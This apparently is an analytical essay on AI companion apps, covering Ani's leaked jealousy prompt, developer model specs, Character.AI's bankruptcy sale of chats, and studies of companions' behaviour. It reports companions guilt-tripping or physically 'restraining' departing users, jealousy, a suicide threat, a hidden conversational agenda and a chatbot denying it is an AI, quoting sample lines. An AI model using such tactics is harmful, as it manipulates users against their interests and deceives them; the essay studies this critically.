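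The copy is on a personal blog that names no source, but 404 Media independently reported that the website had exposed Ani's prompt, and Tech Dev Notes' profile repeats many of the copy's phrases nearly word for word. Still, there was probably never one fixed text. The line for the time of day is blank and one sentence breaks off where another begins, as if software filled in parts of the prompt for each conversation. The copy also includes a Chinese version that differs from the English one. In English, Ani has a "happy, curious voice" and rules for presenting search results, while in Chinese her voice is soft and she has no access to search. The copy is therefore decent evidence of what xAI told Ani to do in the summer of 2025, but weaker evidence of the exact prompt used for any one user.

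It is harder to establish whether xAI later toned Ani down. Tech Dev Notes describes her as "Subtly Overly Possessive" and says she "secretly desires" to be the user's codependent girlfriend. This is milder than the leaked wording and may reflect a revised prompt, but it may just be a paraphrase, and the same profile calls her extremely jealous. A leak shows a prompt at one moment, and a company can change it at any time, so a user in December 2026 can't assume either that Ani still has the 2025 instructions or that xAI has dropped them.

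### What companion apps tell their customers

When selling their products, companion app companies disclose some of what shapes a character, but mostly the part users shape themselves. Their help pages explain which settings users can change, which can leave the impression that no one designed the rest of the character.

| Company | What users can learn from its public wording or the app | What this leaves open |
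|---|---|---|
| Replika | The relationship status the user picks "sets the tone" of the chats | Which expressions of longing the company added to that tone |
| Kindroid | The user writes the personality, backstory and key memories | What the model tended to do before the user wrote anything |
| Nomi | The companion has memory and "a soul" | Who decided how that soul behaves |
| Character.AI | "Everything Characters say is made up" | Whether a plea to stay comes from the character's creator, the story or the company's training |
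| xAI | Users can customise how Ani greets and answers them, and some outfits unlock at higher levels | The order to be jealous, until the leak |

When a company does say what a feature is for, its answer seems to depend partly on the audience. Replika tells users that its unprompted notifications are check-ins, while Meta's internal guidelines for a similar feature reportedly named retention as an aim. A message can serve both purposes, and a company writing for customers has good reason to mention only the check-in, though the two companies may also want different things from these messages.

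Nomi goes further and speaks of its companions as if they had minds of their own. In 2025, after one of its chatbots had given a user instructions for suicide, the company told MIT Technology Review that it did not want to censor its AI's "language and thoughts". The worry behind this is reasonable, since crude filters can cut off a distressed person who needs to talk. But Nomi's makers chose the model, its training and its limits, and attributing the resulting words to the companion is close to the opposite of authorship disclosure.

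None of this proves that Replika, Kindroid or Nomi runs a timer like the one behind Leo's message to Dana. A help page might not mention a timer because the company doesn't have one or because it hasn't disclosed it. Users can't tell which is true without an explicit statement, such as "we do not train our companions to discourage you from leaving", that somebody could check and hold the company to.

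The companies are vaguer still about later changes. Replika's terms reserve the right to alter or discontinue the service, and in 2023 the company removed erotic role-play from relationships that users had already formed. In October 2026, the Character.AI Team's *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) said the company intended to notify subscribers in advance of any change "that affects paid features". That promise would not cover an update that made Leo needier, because Dana's paid features would stay the same. She would have to work out from his messages that something had changed.

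### What the large developers promise about their models

The rules that large developers write for their models can cover more of these relationships than an app's own terms do, since they can apply both to apps that use a developer's model and to people who fall in love with ChatGPT or Claude directly. These rules describe how developers intend their models to behave, and a model may not fully follow them.

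Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) mostly sets out priorities for the company's model, Claude, to weigh, and contains relatively few fixed rules. In one of the firmer passages, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Claude is told to "never deny being an AI to a user who sincerely wants to know", even while it plays another AI persona. The constitution therefore draws the same line between the story and a sincere question that philosophers draw, and requires Claude to disclose that it is an AI when the question is sincere.

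Anthropic lets businesses that build products on Claude give it a persona with another name and personality, and have it decline to reveal its system prompt. They may not turn it against users, for example by having it exploit a person's emotions to get them to act against their own interests. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people return to because the friendship does them good and not because they feel compelled. Claude may give emotional support, but it should also care whether the person has other people to rely on.

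Suppose Leo ran on Claude and Claude followed these rules perfectly. He could still be called Leo, be a little insecure and decline to recite his instructions. If Dana sincerely asked whether he was human, he would have to tell her the truth. If the app's system prompt told him to make her feel guilty for going out to dinner, he should refuse, but Dana wouldn't learn that the company had given him that instruction. He would also still send her a harmless "I missed you" when the timer fired, with no explanation.

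One idea in the constitution comes close to authorship disclosure. Claude should treat it as a warning sign if it is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing. A scheduled reproach would fail that test. But the model uses the test to examine its own conduct, and the test doesn't require the model, or the company that wrote the prompt, to disclose anything.

OpenAI has come closer to such a commitment. In the October 2025 edition of its *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, the company promised users of its own consumer products, including ChatGPT, transparency about "the important rules and reasons behind our models' behavior". The word "reasons" matters because Ani's prompt gave no purpose. OpenAI also committed to further transparency when it significantly changes its models' behaviour, for instance through system messages. If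 ChatGPT had a hidden instruction to express longing after an absence, a user could fairly argue that this promise covered it.

The promise applies only to OpenAI's own products, so it doesn't cover a companion app that another developer builds on an OpenAI model. The Spec lets such developers assign personas and keep their instructions confidential. OpenAI decides which changes count as significant, and it provides the transparency mainly by publishing the Spec, a long, general document that few people would think to open after an affectionate message. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI also pledges never to use system messages in products like ChatGPT to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity. This protects someone who asks ChatGPT about an election better than someone who asks whether it missed her.

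The 2025 edition also discouraged language that could foster isolation or emotional reliance, even when a user regards the assistant as a companion. OpenAI has since gone further for teenagers. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update of 18 August 2026 clarified what kinds of relational interaction are appropriate for them. *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (Elgan, 2026) reports that the teen version is not allowed to suggest that it has personal feelings for the user. Elgan takes this as an admission that OpenAI can switch harmful features off for adults too and chooses not to. It is hard to dispute that OpenAI could do this, and the teen version shows a company setting how much affection a model expresses according to the customer's age. But Elgan's criticism of OpenAI's choice assumes that what is bad for a 14-year-old is bad for an adult, and many adults who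 chose a romantic companion would disagree.

OpenAI reorganised the document again on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* groups the guidance under five values, including "honesty and transparency" and "human agency". Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises the first as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, and the second as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The second value could support disclosing authorship, since Dana can't choose well about a message whose purpose she doesn't know. But it is so broad that the model, or OpenAI, must decide whether it calls for an explanation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new text similar to the old in philosophy and in practice. The 2025 wording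 is therefore still a fair guide to OpenAI's approach, but not to its exact commitments.

Microsoft AI has proposed a *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for its own models and invited public comment on it. The 37-page draft starts from a different concern, keeping humans in meaningful control of very capable AI, and is meant to guide development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*).

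Human control is a safeguard against models that disobey people, so it does not stop a companion from sulking when people instruct it to. If Ani was following her prompt when she shouted at a user for mentioning another woman, she was under complete human control. The people in control worked for xAI and did not include the user. A commitment to human control helps Dana only if it also specifies what she may know and what she, rather than the company, may decide.

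Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules forbid lying, restrict manipulation and discourage unhealthy reliance. Neither company requires a companion, or the app around it, to tell users which feelings somebody set and why. OpenAI's 2025 promise comes closest to such a requirement, while Microsoft's emphasis on human control is further from it. A companion company that trains its own model, or downloads one with public weights, does not have to follow any of these rules.

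### Who owns the companion

Character.AI's bankruptcy shows that a character and the record of what a user has told it can both be for sale. Character Technologies, which runs the app, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* reports that its chief executive, Colin Adams, cited legal costs, difficulty becoming profitable and investors' fear of litigation. According to the company's filings, the app had about 12 million monthly users, who spent about two hours a day on it.

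That day, the company told users that its privacy policy still protected their information and that they could delete their accounts or export their data. It hoped for a buyer who would keep the platform running, and would otherwise wind it down. In a court notice reproduced in the Character.AI Team's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), it sought to dispose of "all or substantially all of its assets", free and clear of earlier claims. According to California's attorney general, as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026), those assets included chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts, each linked to the user's profile, and risk scores that the company had given to users it flagged. The attorney general also quoted the privacy policy, in which the company had told users "we do not sell personal information".

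A chatbot posing as a therapist made a stronger promise when it assured consumer groups testing the app, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." Jones (2026), in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, takes the exchange from a filing by 39 states and the District of Columbia. The promise fit the therapist role, but the company held the conversation on its servers and could sell it. The app's notice that everything characters say is made up technically applied to the promise, but it didn't include what a person deciding whether to confide something needed to know, which was who else would have it.

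Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC signed a contract on 16 November to buy Character.AI's app, models, brand and user chats for $10 million. According to *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026), the contract required a court order letting the chats and account data move without anyone's further consent, and a finding that the buyer was not liable for earlier "user interactions". Character.AI's promises in it about privacy consents and age checks expired at closing, and the buyer committed to no privacy or safety rules after that. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that an earlier template for the sale contained none of the nine conditions that the 39 states and the District had asked for.

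By late November, 42 attorneys general opposed the sale. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that the buyer was formed the day before its bid. Maryland's attorney general objected that children had "trusted these chatbots with their innermost thoughts" (quoted in Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). A lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center called bankruptcy a way to "get out of all your privacy obligations free of charge" (quoted in EPIC's *AI Weekly*).

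The price rose at auction, and on 2 December the company named Smirks and Pangs the winner with a bid of over $32 million, of which $24.7 million is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Octave Fund I, a venture fund run by a New York investment firm, owns Smirks and Pangs, according to Faisal's *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (2026). Disney will pay $20 million to license some of the company's intellectual property, but not the chats. The court is due to consider both deals on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete them around the end of the month.

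Character.AI denies that this is a sale of user data to a data buyer. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (Character.AI Team, 2026) explains that user information is moving with the platform so that people can keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, and that no accounts of under-18 users will transfer. This is a fair point, though a limited one. Someone who has talked to the same character every night for two years may dread losing it far more than a change of owner, and a rule that destroyed every chat at bankruptcy would end her relationship to protect her privacy. She can export her data, but that wouldn't let her keep talking to the character.

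For a user in Dana's place, the sale would also change who can write the character's feelings. The new owner would have the models, the characters and a long record of what kept each person talking. It would also have paid over $32 million for an app that had struggled to make a profit, which gives it a reason to try to earn more from those two hours a day. It may leave the characters as they are. But any explanation the old company had given her of why her companion missed her would describe the policy of a firm that no longer ran him. The contract signed in November did not commit the buyer to any safety rules that would require it to give her a new one.

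## Audits and experiments on companions that seek closeness or resist goodbyes

Researchers have also studied companions from outside by saying goodbye to them, collecting users' chats, and building their own companions whose warmth they could control. These methods show how companions behave and how people react, but they are much weaker evidence of why companions behave that way.

### Saying goodbye to six apps

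A goodbye is a good moment to look for retention behaviour because the user has just said she wants to leave. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two colleagues, Zeliha Oğuz-Uğuralp and Ahmet Kaan-Uğuralp, ran the largest study of these moments. They first found that nearly a quarter of real users of three companion apps said goodbye before leaving. The others closed the app without a goodbye, so a companion can reply to only a minority of departures.

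The team then tested Replika, Character.AI, Chai, PolyBuzz, Talkie and Flourish, using a GPT model in place of human users. After four exchanges, the researchers sent a stock goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the reply. They did this 200 times per app, or 1,200 times in all, opening a new account or conversation each time so that the app couldn't draw on earlier chats. Two people sorted the replies and agreed almost every time.

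They found six tactics. The examples below come from the apps, except the last, which is a description. The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting that the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already? We were just starting to get to know each other!" | 34% |
| Implying that leaving hurts the companion | "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% |
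| Pressing for an answer | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave? I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% |
| Hinting at something the user will miss | "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 16% |
| Restraining the user, in words | "Grabs you by the arm before you can leave", followed by a refusal | 13% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The companion carries on with the conversation | 3% |

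PolyBuzz used at least one tactic in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.AI in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. Flourish, which is designed for mental health and wellbeing, never used any.

The five apps other than Flourish average 37%, or 374 manipulative replies out of 1,000. Including Flourish lowers the share to 31%. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) also reports the 37% figure. An earlier version of the paper gave 43%, which matches the counts for each app only if Chai is left out as well as Flourish. That may be how the earlier figure arose, but this is a guess.

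These percentages come from short chats with simulated users who had no history with the companion. They don't show how often a companion pleads with someone it has talked to for a year, and an app may have changed since the test. But the brevity of the chats also makes the result more telling, because the simulated user had not spent weeks encouraging the companion to be clingy.

### What the replies do to people, and to the company

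To test whether such replies work, the team ran an experiment with 1,161 paid volunteers. Each chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a chatbot the researchers built on OpenAI's GPT-4 to talk like a companion app. The volunteers then had to say goodbye, and Jessie answered either politely or with one of the first five tactics in the table. After that, they could leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

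People who got the polite reply sent an average of 0.23 further messages. Those who read that Jessie had "one more thing" to say sent 3.6, which is the basis for the paper's widely quoted claim that manipulative farewells raise engagement by up to 14 times. The multiple is so large partly because the polite reply drew so few messages. The other tactics produced between 0.9 and 1.6. Even the most effective reply kept people for only 98 seconds, compared with 16 after the polite one. A minute and a half is a small loss on one evening, but someone like Dana, who talks to Leo most evenings, could lose it repeatedly.

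The volunteers also rated how they felt when they read Jessie's reply, and the team estimated how much of the extra engagement each feeling explained. Curiosity explained much of the effect of "one more thing". Anger helped explain the extra messages and words under every tactic, but not the extra time, which suggests that angry people stayed just long enough to object. One wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". Enjoyment explained none of the tactics' effect.

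Guilt also explained none of the effect. The argument about Leo's reproaches assumes that guilt might bring Dana home from dinner, but the best-known experiment on manipulative farewells provides no evidence that guilt works this way. It could still have an effect in a long relationship, since the team had doubted that a single chat with a stranger would produce much guilt. The estimates for curiosity and anger are less secure than the main result because the researchers could randomly assign the replies but not the feelings.

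Many volunteers kept writing out of politeness, even though they knew they were talking to a chatbot. The team read 250 conversations in which the volunteer had answered Jessie's reply. The answer was courteous in 43% of them, and in 75% the volunteer repeated that they were leaving. After Jessie described grabbing one volunteer by the arm, the volunteer offered to come back "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST".

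Another experiment, with 1,160 Americans, compared chats of five and fifteen minutes. The "one more thing" reply worked equally well after both, so its effect does not seem to depend on a bond with the companion. The volunteers in these experiments said goodbye because the researchers told them to, and some may not have minded staying. People with a real reason to leave might have been harder to keep in the chat.

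Manipulative farewells can also drive customers away. In the last experiment, 1,137 people read a goodbye exchange from a fictional app and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using it. The average was 46 after a neutral reply, 70 after "I need you!" and 74 after the grab by the arm. The two harsher replies also made people more willing to warn others about the app and more likely to think the company deserved to be sued. But the average after "one more thing" was 43, about the same as after the neutral reply, although readers found it more manipulative.

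The tactic that held people longest therefore did the company the least harm. A company that watched its complaints and cancellations would have reason to drop the grabbing and begging, but little reason to drop its most effective tactic. These results are only stated intentions about an app that nobody used, and real customers may be more or less forgiving. Still, they give little reason to hope that the market will remove retention behaviour by itself. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), a summary of a talk by De Freitas, adds that curiosity holds people less easily when they perceive manipulative intent, which is one reason to test whether telling users about such intent would protect them.

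### Jealousy and quarrels in longer relationships

Chen and Hiniker studied what happens in relationships with companion AIs over months. They interviewed 16 participants from seven countries, who used more than a dozen products, for about an hour each. Ten were still in the relationship. Thirteen also shared excerpts from their chats, so the study does not rely on memory alone.

Several users described jealous companions. One woman told her Character.AI companion that she had a boyfriend, and he asked, "Oh, why do you have another man?" He reacted a little better when she started calling her boyfriend "my boy best friend". Another woman played a student trying to follow a lecture by her companion, the professor, but he kept bringing up the male student in the next seat. The same companion repeatedly asked whether she really loved him and did not accept her answer when she swore that she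 did.

Companions also pushed relationships to become more intimate. A woman who used Claude and Gemini had been discussing a topic with her AI when it wrote an essay about it that ended with "Thanks to my human partner". When she asked what it meant, it asked whether she would be willing to be its partner, and she said yes. A man using ChatGPT set up a scene in which he and his companion slept in separate rooms, and she wrote herself into his bed. Two women complained that their companions kept turning conversations sexual after being asked to stop.

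The user-made character who told the woman, "If you leave me, I'm gonna kill myself," had earlier called her an idiot and told her to change her dress before a party because she would attract attention. She knew he was not a real person but was still frightened. She left despite the threat and is now afraid to try another AI relationship.

One participant linked the drama to money. When she argued with her companion on the app BIMOBIMO, he would angrily block her and she would have to win him back. Her free messages were limited, and during an argument "you'll use up your limits really fast". This is the study's clearest case of a quarrel that made money for the company. It is weaker evidence that anyone designed quarrels for that purpose, since a long, happy conversation would also have used up her free messages.

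Chen and Hiniker call these behaviours "relationship-based deceptive patterns", meaning interface patterns that benefit the product by exploiting people's impulse to build and look after relationships. They conclude that companions "are designed to hold onto their users". Their evidence shows convincingly that the behaviour occurs on many products and can hurt users. It can't show how common the behaviour is, because some participants had posted publicly about their relationships, participants chose which chats to share, and interviewers asked whether they had ever had a conflict with their companion. The claim about design goes even further beyond the evidence, because the study examined what users received, not any company's instructions or training.

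Not every companion discouraged its user from seeing other people. When a woman told her Replika that she would like to go out and meet people, it replied, "You should talk to people," and then added, "But until then, you always have me." The second sentence might be a retention tactic or simply kind, and we can't tell which from the chat log.

### Turning closeness up and down

Users choose their companions, so studies of existing relationships can't easily separate the effects of a warm companion from the traits of the people who want one. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* by randomly assigning people to versions of one model that differed in how much relationship-seeking behavior they showed.

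They made the versions by changing the model's internal workings. As a language model processes text, it represents it as long lists of numbers. The researchers trained a further list, called a steering vector, that pushes these numbers towards relationship-seeking replies. If $h$ is the model's internal state and $v$ is the steering vector, the altered state is

$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

where $\lambda$ sets the dose. At $\lambda = 0$ the model behaves as usual. At $+1$ it jokes, expresses emotion, claims to have lived through things and shows an interest in the user as a person, while at $-1$ it is cold and formal. Unlike an instruction in a prompt, the dose can vary smoothly, and a user can't easily talk the model out of it. The researchers used five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, a model that is small by current standards.

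In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 talked to a version only once and answered questions a month later. The topics were also randomly assigned, with half the conversations about emotional and personal matters and the rest about British policy debates.

In the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Attachment, however, grew over the month. Participants' weekly ratings of how sad they felt when conversations ended rose in every group, slightly faster with the warm versions. Much of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. Users of the warm versions were also more inclined to seek AI companionship in future.

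As warmth increased, appeal and attachment both peaked around $\lambda = 0.5$ and fell at the highest dose, where the model may have seemed overbearing. Scores for 100 leading models released between 2023 and 2025 showed that they had been growing more relationship-seeking. The typical 2025 model scored about 0.28, closer to the 0.5 peak than to the highest dose.

By the end, 23% of participants were growing sadder at parting while liking the model less. Kirk and colleagues read this gap between wanting and liking as an early sign of dependency. They estimate one additional case of this pattern for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, or one for every 11 when the conversations were also emotional. This is a classification of trends in ratings, not a diagnosis of addiction.

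A month with the warm versions did not make people measurably less lonely, anxious or depressed than a month with the cold ones. Chats with the warm versions left people in a slightly better mood, but this benefit faded over the weeks. The trial shows that people can become more attached to a companion without being any better off. A company that tracks attachment through return visits could easily mistake it for satisfaction. The trial doesn't show that warm companions harm the average user, and people who choose a companion because they are lonely may respond differently from a cross-section of British adults.

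After four weeks in the trial, users of the warm versions also thought of their model more as a friend and were somewhat more inclined to believe that AI systems really are conscious. A single conversation did not have that effect on beliefs about consciousness. A month of warm conversation could therefore weaken the effect of telling users on the first day that the companion has no feelings.

There is also evidence against treating companions as exceptionally habit-forming. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming. People do not usually demand that crossword makers explain why their puzzles are habit-forming, so the case for authorship disclosure has to rest on how a companion keeps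 its users, not merely on their coming back.

### Whether the behaviour shows a policy

None of these studies found a company instructing a companion to plead. De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette that his team had come to see emotional manipulation as "a new engagement tactic", and the word "tactic" implies intent. But the team's paper leaves open whether the behaviour comes from developers' prompts, training for engagement or side effects of training, and whether designers know how common it is.

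*Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) audited Replika by having simulated users talk to paid accounts set to boyfriend or girlfriend mode. Replika expressed curiosity more often than any other emotion, and the paper suggests that this works as a strategy for keeping users engaged. Curiosity may well have that effect without being intended to. Friends also ask about each other's days, and a model trained on human conversation would do the same without any strategy.

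*Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026), a report for the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights organisation in Washington, lists 37 dark patterns that could apply to chatbots. A dark pattern is a design that steers users into acting for the product's benefit and against their own interests. The patterns come from earlier research on websites, games and social media, and the report sorts them into five groups: exploiting users' data and memories, misleading users, prolonging their use, creating false emotional connection and pressing them to pay. The report gives examples of what could go wrong but does not measure how often it happens.

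Their examples include both fixed and model-generated text. When ChatGPT suggests a break after a long session, the button to "keep chatting" is black and prominent, while the option to leave, "This was helpful", is fainter. A companion app called Cute AI, described in 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative ‘Dark Patterns’ of AI Chatbots*, begs departing users to stay and makes them choose between "no problem" and "still leave cruelly". The company is plainly responsible for the wording of buttons in its app. Meta's chatbot, asked to keep a secret, promised, "Cross my heart, won't tell a soul". A model generated those words in reply to a particular user, and their origin is much less certain.

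Joshi and colleagues accept that chatbots can produce dark patterns without anyone intending them, but argue that differences between platforms point to design choices. The farewell audit can be used to test this, since two rival explanations could account for much of what it found.

One possible explanation is that users wrote the pleading characters. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers chose at random from the popular characters on the screen. If possessive lovers are popular, this method will find a lot of possessiveness, whatever the company wants. That could explain some of the very high rates on PolyBuzz and Talkie, and it is a strong explanation for the suicide threat in Chen and Hiniker's study. It explains the Replika results poorly, because the researchers created a new profile for each conversation there and still got a manipulative reply 31% of the time.

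The other explanation is that the models were imitating romantic fiction, in which lovers often beg each other to stay. A companion that describes itself grabbing someone's arm is writing in the style of online role-play. The behavior of general assistants in Chen and Hiniker's study supports this explanation too, because nobody markets ChatGPT or Claude as a jealous lover. When one man told his ChatGPT companion that he was tired of studying, it replied that it wondered whether he would "stop talking to me altogether" once life improved. OpenAI's published rules discourage language that fosters emotional reliance, so a company's model can evidently behave in ways that its stated policy opposes.

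Training can also favour warmth even when no one is trying to retain users. Kirk and colleagues point out that developers usually train models on people's ratings of single conversations, and that relationship-seeking models are most appealing in that setting. A developer who wanted only to please those raters could end up with a model that people grow attached to but gradually like less.

The mix of tactics in the audit is another reason to doubt that companies planned it carefully. A company that wanted to keep customers for years would choose "one more thing", which kept people chatting longest and annoyed them least. Yet that tactic appeared in only 16% of the manipulative replies, while begging and restraint, which made people want to quit, together appeared in about a third. This looks more like imitation than a planned retention strategy. It would also fit a cruder policy of rewarding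 whatever gets another message, since every tactic tested got people to keep writing.

Chai has been more open than the other companies about training its chatbot to get replies, yet of the five apps that used tactics to keep users from leaving, Chai used them least often. The researchers tested Chai through a programming interface, which may not behave exactly as the app does. Even so, its low rate is a reason not to assume that training for engagement must lead to pleading at goodbyes.

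Flourish is the strongest evidence that companies have a choice, because it did not manipulate users once in 200 goodbyes. Its makers may have told the model not to plead, trained it differently or simply avoided romantic role-play. The other companies could presumably have reduced the manipulation if they had looked for it and wanted it gone. It is therefore fair to infer that they allowed it, at least once they knew about it, and they could have found out by testing a few hundred goodbyes. Inferring that they ordered it requires different evidence, such as the jealousy written into Ani's prompt.

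A disclosure such as "We programmed Leo to plead when you leave" would be false if the pleading came from a user's character description or from romance novels in the model's training data. A disclosure that could be true in all of these cases is "Leo sometimes pleads when you leave, we know that this keeps people chatting, and we have not stopped it." Outsiders could narrow down the causes by giving the same character description to several apps and comparing the goodbyes.

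## Studies of what users know, want and feel when the company shows through

Telling users who decides how a companion expresses affection is worthwhile only if they don't already know and at least some of them want to. Researchers have seldom asked users about this directly, but users' answers to questions about privacy, software updates and safety rules give a fair idea of when they think about the company and when they forget it.

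### When users notice the company

Many users trust the companion but distrust the company behind it. Chiu and Foote (2026), in *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?*, interviewed 15 users of companion apps, ten of whom mainly used Replika. One said that "mostly the company behind it" raised privacy concerns, more than the technology did. Another felt safer telling secrets to a Replika than to a person because there was no risk of "someone like her telling somebody". Several withheld their full names or photos, which makes more sense as a precaution against a company than against a confidant. One was happy for the companion to share their conversations "with whatever tech family she feels comfortable with", as though the companion could decide who saw them. The interviews were about personal data, so they don't show whether these users suspected the company of setting the companion's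 feelings.

Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026) came closer to that question in *Large Language Lovers*, a study of people whose companions mostly run on general assistants such as ChatGPT. They used 41,867 posts and comments from the Reddit forum r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a survey of 43 people and 13 interviews. Survey respondents rated themselves as the biggest influence on the relationship, followed by the companion and then the AI company, with online communities and their own social circle lower. The gap between companion and company was too small to be statistically reliable, so these respondents did not overlook the company's influence.

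But users notice the company mainly when it takes something away. After OpenAI replaced its model GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, people described their companions as "censored" or "lobotomized", as if the company had harmed someone they knew. They tended to credit the companion itself when it did something that deepened the relationship, such as suddenly calling someone "wife" or voicing a fear of disappearing. Some companions urged their users to move them to another firm's model, and some users did. A company that had designed such pleas to keep its customers would not have wanted that result, which is another reason to be careful about assuming that every plea reflects company policy.

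Not everyone in the study separated the companion from the company so clearly. Participants with more technical knowledge tended to describe a companion's apparent will as patterns from its training data. But users commonly blame the company for cold replies and credit the companion for warm ones, although the company's training shaped both. Whom users credit may affect their wellbeing, since *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) found that users' sense of the companion's agency was among the factors most strongly associated with its psychological effects on them.

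Long-term users can be much more suspicious. Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026), in *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, interviewed 20 of them. One had found that pressing "retry" four or five times got past an app's filters, and concluded that the developers must know this. Another believed companies professed concern for attached users to hide cost-cutting. Neither had inside evidence and both may be wrong, but users have to guess when a company explains little.

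One of these interviews describes a dispute over whether users or the company caused a companion's behavior. The participant had used a Nomi companion to work through emotions, and it developed a sexual fetish that persisted despite repeated correction. The participant recalled that when people reported such problems in user forums, the lead developer would reply, "you must have said it somewhere, and the AI picked up on it". He could have been right, because companions do pick things up from their users, but users had no way to check, and the company blaming them held the evidence.

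### What people made of a chatbot's hidden plan

*Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026) asked people who they thought had been steering their conversations with a companion chatbot, then showed them who had. The researchers built the companion, called Day, and recruited 22 adults by word of mouth, with an average age of 24, from more than a dozen countries. Participants chatted with Day for an average of 3.4 hours each over about a month, although the study required only 40 minutes.

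The participants knew that Day was an AI imitating a person, but not that it had a plan for each session. Before each chat, one language model read the participant's entire history and wrote a psychological profile, a list of shared memories, advice on how to approach the person and goals for the conversation. A second model used this material to write Day's messages. The researchers also switched Day between two strategies on fixed dates. In one, it kept probing the same topic, and in the other it got "bored" and changed the subject. Eighteen participants encountered both.

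In a final interview, participants reread their own chats, then looked at excerpts from other people's, and finally saw Day's files on them. Half had already felt at times that Day had an agenda. One woman said she was "just responding to Day, who had more control". When a man tried to drop a subject, Day answered, "Come on, that's it? I'm invested now..." Others thought they were in charge, including a woman who answered Day's questions with questions of her own so that it would work for her.

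Yun and colleagues conclude that control shifted between participants and Day from turn to turn. This describes the chats well, but the two sides were not equal, because somebody else had written Day's strategy and could replace it overnight. The researchers acknowledge this, calling the provider an "invisible third actor". Participants had trouble detecting it, and when Day's behaviour changed, some thought Day was having an off day. If users of commercial companions reason the same way, they will attribute product decisions to the character's mood.

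Participants reacted differently to the reveal. One man had "no clue" beforehand that Day had goals. One woman now thought Day had been "the mastermind of our conversation", but also that seeing its plan would have helped her keep up with its questions. Another man approved of the strategies, because without them he might have been "talking to a wet blanket". He would still rather not have known about them, for fear of "constantly thinking about it" and looking for hooks. Another woman said it didn't matter at all, since nobody needs to know how a vacuum cleaner works to use one. Her answer is hard to reconcile with the paper's report that the reveal changed how all 22 participants saw Day's intentions.

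Eleven participants reconsidered moments when Day had seemed to learn something about them. One had believed that Day noticed their reluctance to go deeper, then learned that the strategy in use at the time never went deeper with anybody. Sixteen still credited Day with responding to them, and people continued to talk about what Day "wanted". Twelve wanted controls, such as a way to tell Day to "stop digging so deep on days I'm tired". This is a practical argument for authorship disclosure that has little to do with deception, because people can't ask to change a setting until they know it exists.

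The study also suggests that honesty does not always reduce immersion. The researchers had told Day to present itself as human, and when one participant asked how an AI could eat pizza, it denied being an AI. Five participants objected to such claims. One said that Day's story about having lunch should have drawn her in but "had the opposite effect".

These reactions are only a rough guide to how Dana would react to the truth about Leo. Participants saw the strategy together with an intimate profile of themselves, so some of their unease may have been about the profile. No company earned money from Day's persistence, so participants weren't reacting to a profit motive. They also learned of the strategy only after the last chat, so the study can't show whether knowing it earlier would have changed their behavior. Yun and colleagues recommend "translucent" design, in which users can look up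 the AI's current strategy at any time. This would suit both the man who feared hooks and the woman who wanted the plan, if users can see that there is something to look up.

### The month Replika's companions turned cold

Travis Butterworth, a leatherworker in Denver, had been with his Replika, Lily Rose, for three years and had "married" her in the app. Early in February 2023 she began to rebuff him. Tong reported in *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* that Replika had removed erotic role play, and companions now answered sexual advances with "Let's do something we're both comfortable with." This reply made a company rule sound like the companion's own reluctance. Whenever Lily Rose turned cold again, Butterworth suspected code updates, but he still pitied her. He felt that little of the old Lily Rose was left, and it hurt him most that she seemed to know it.

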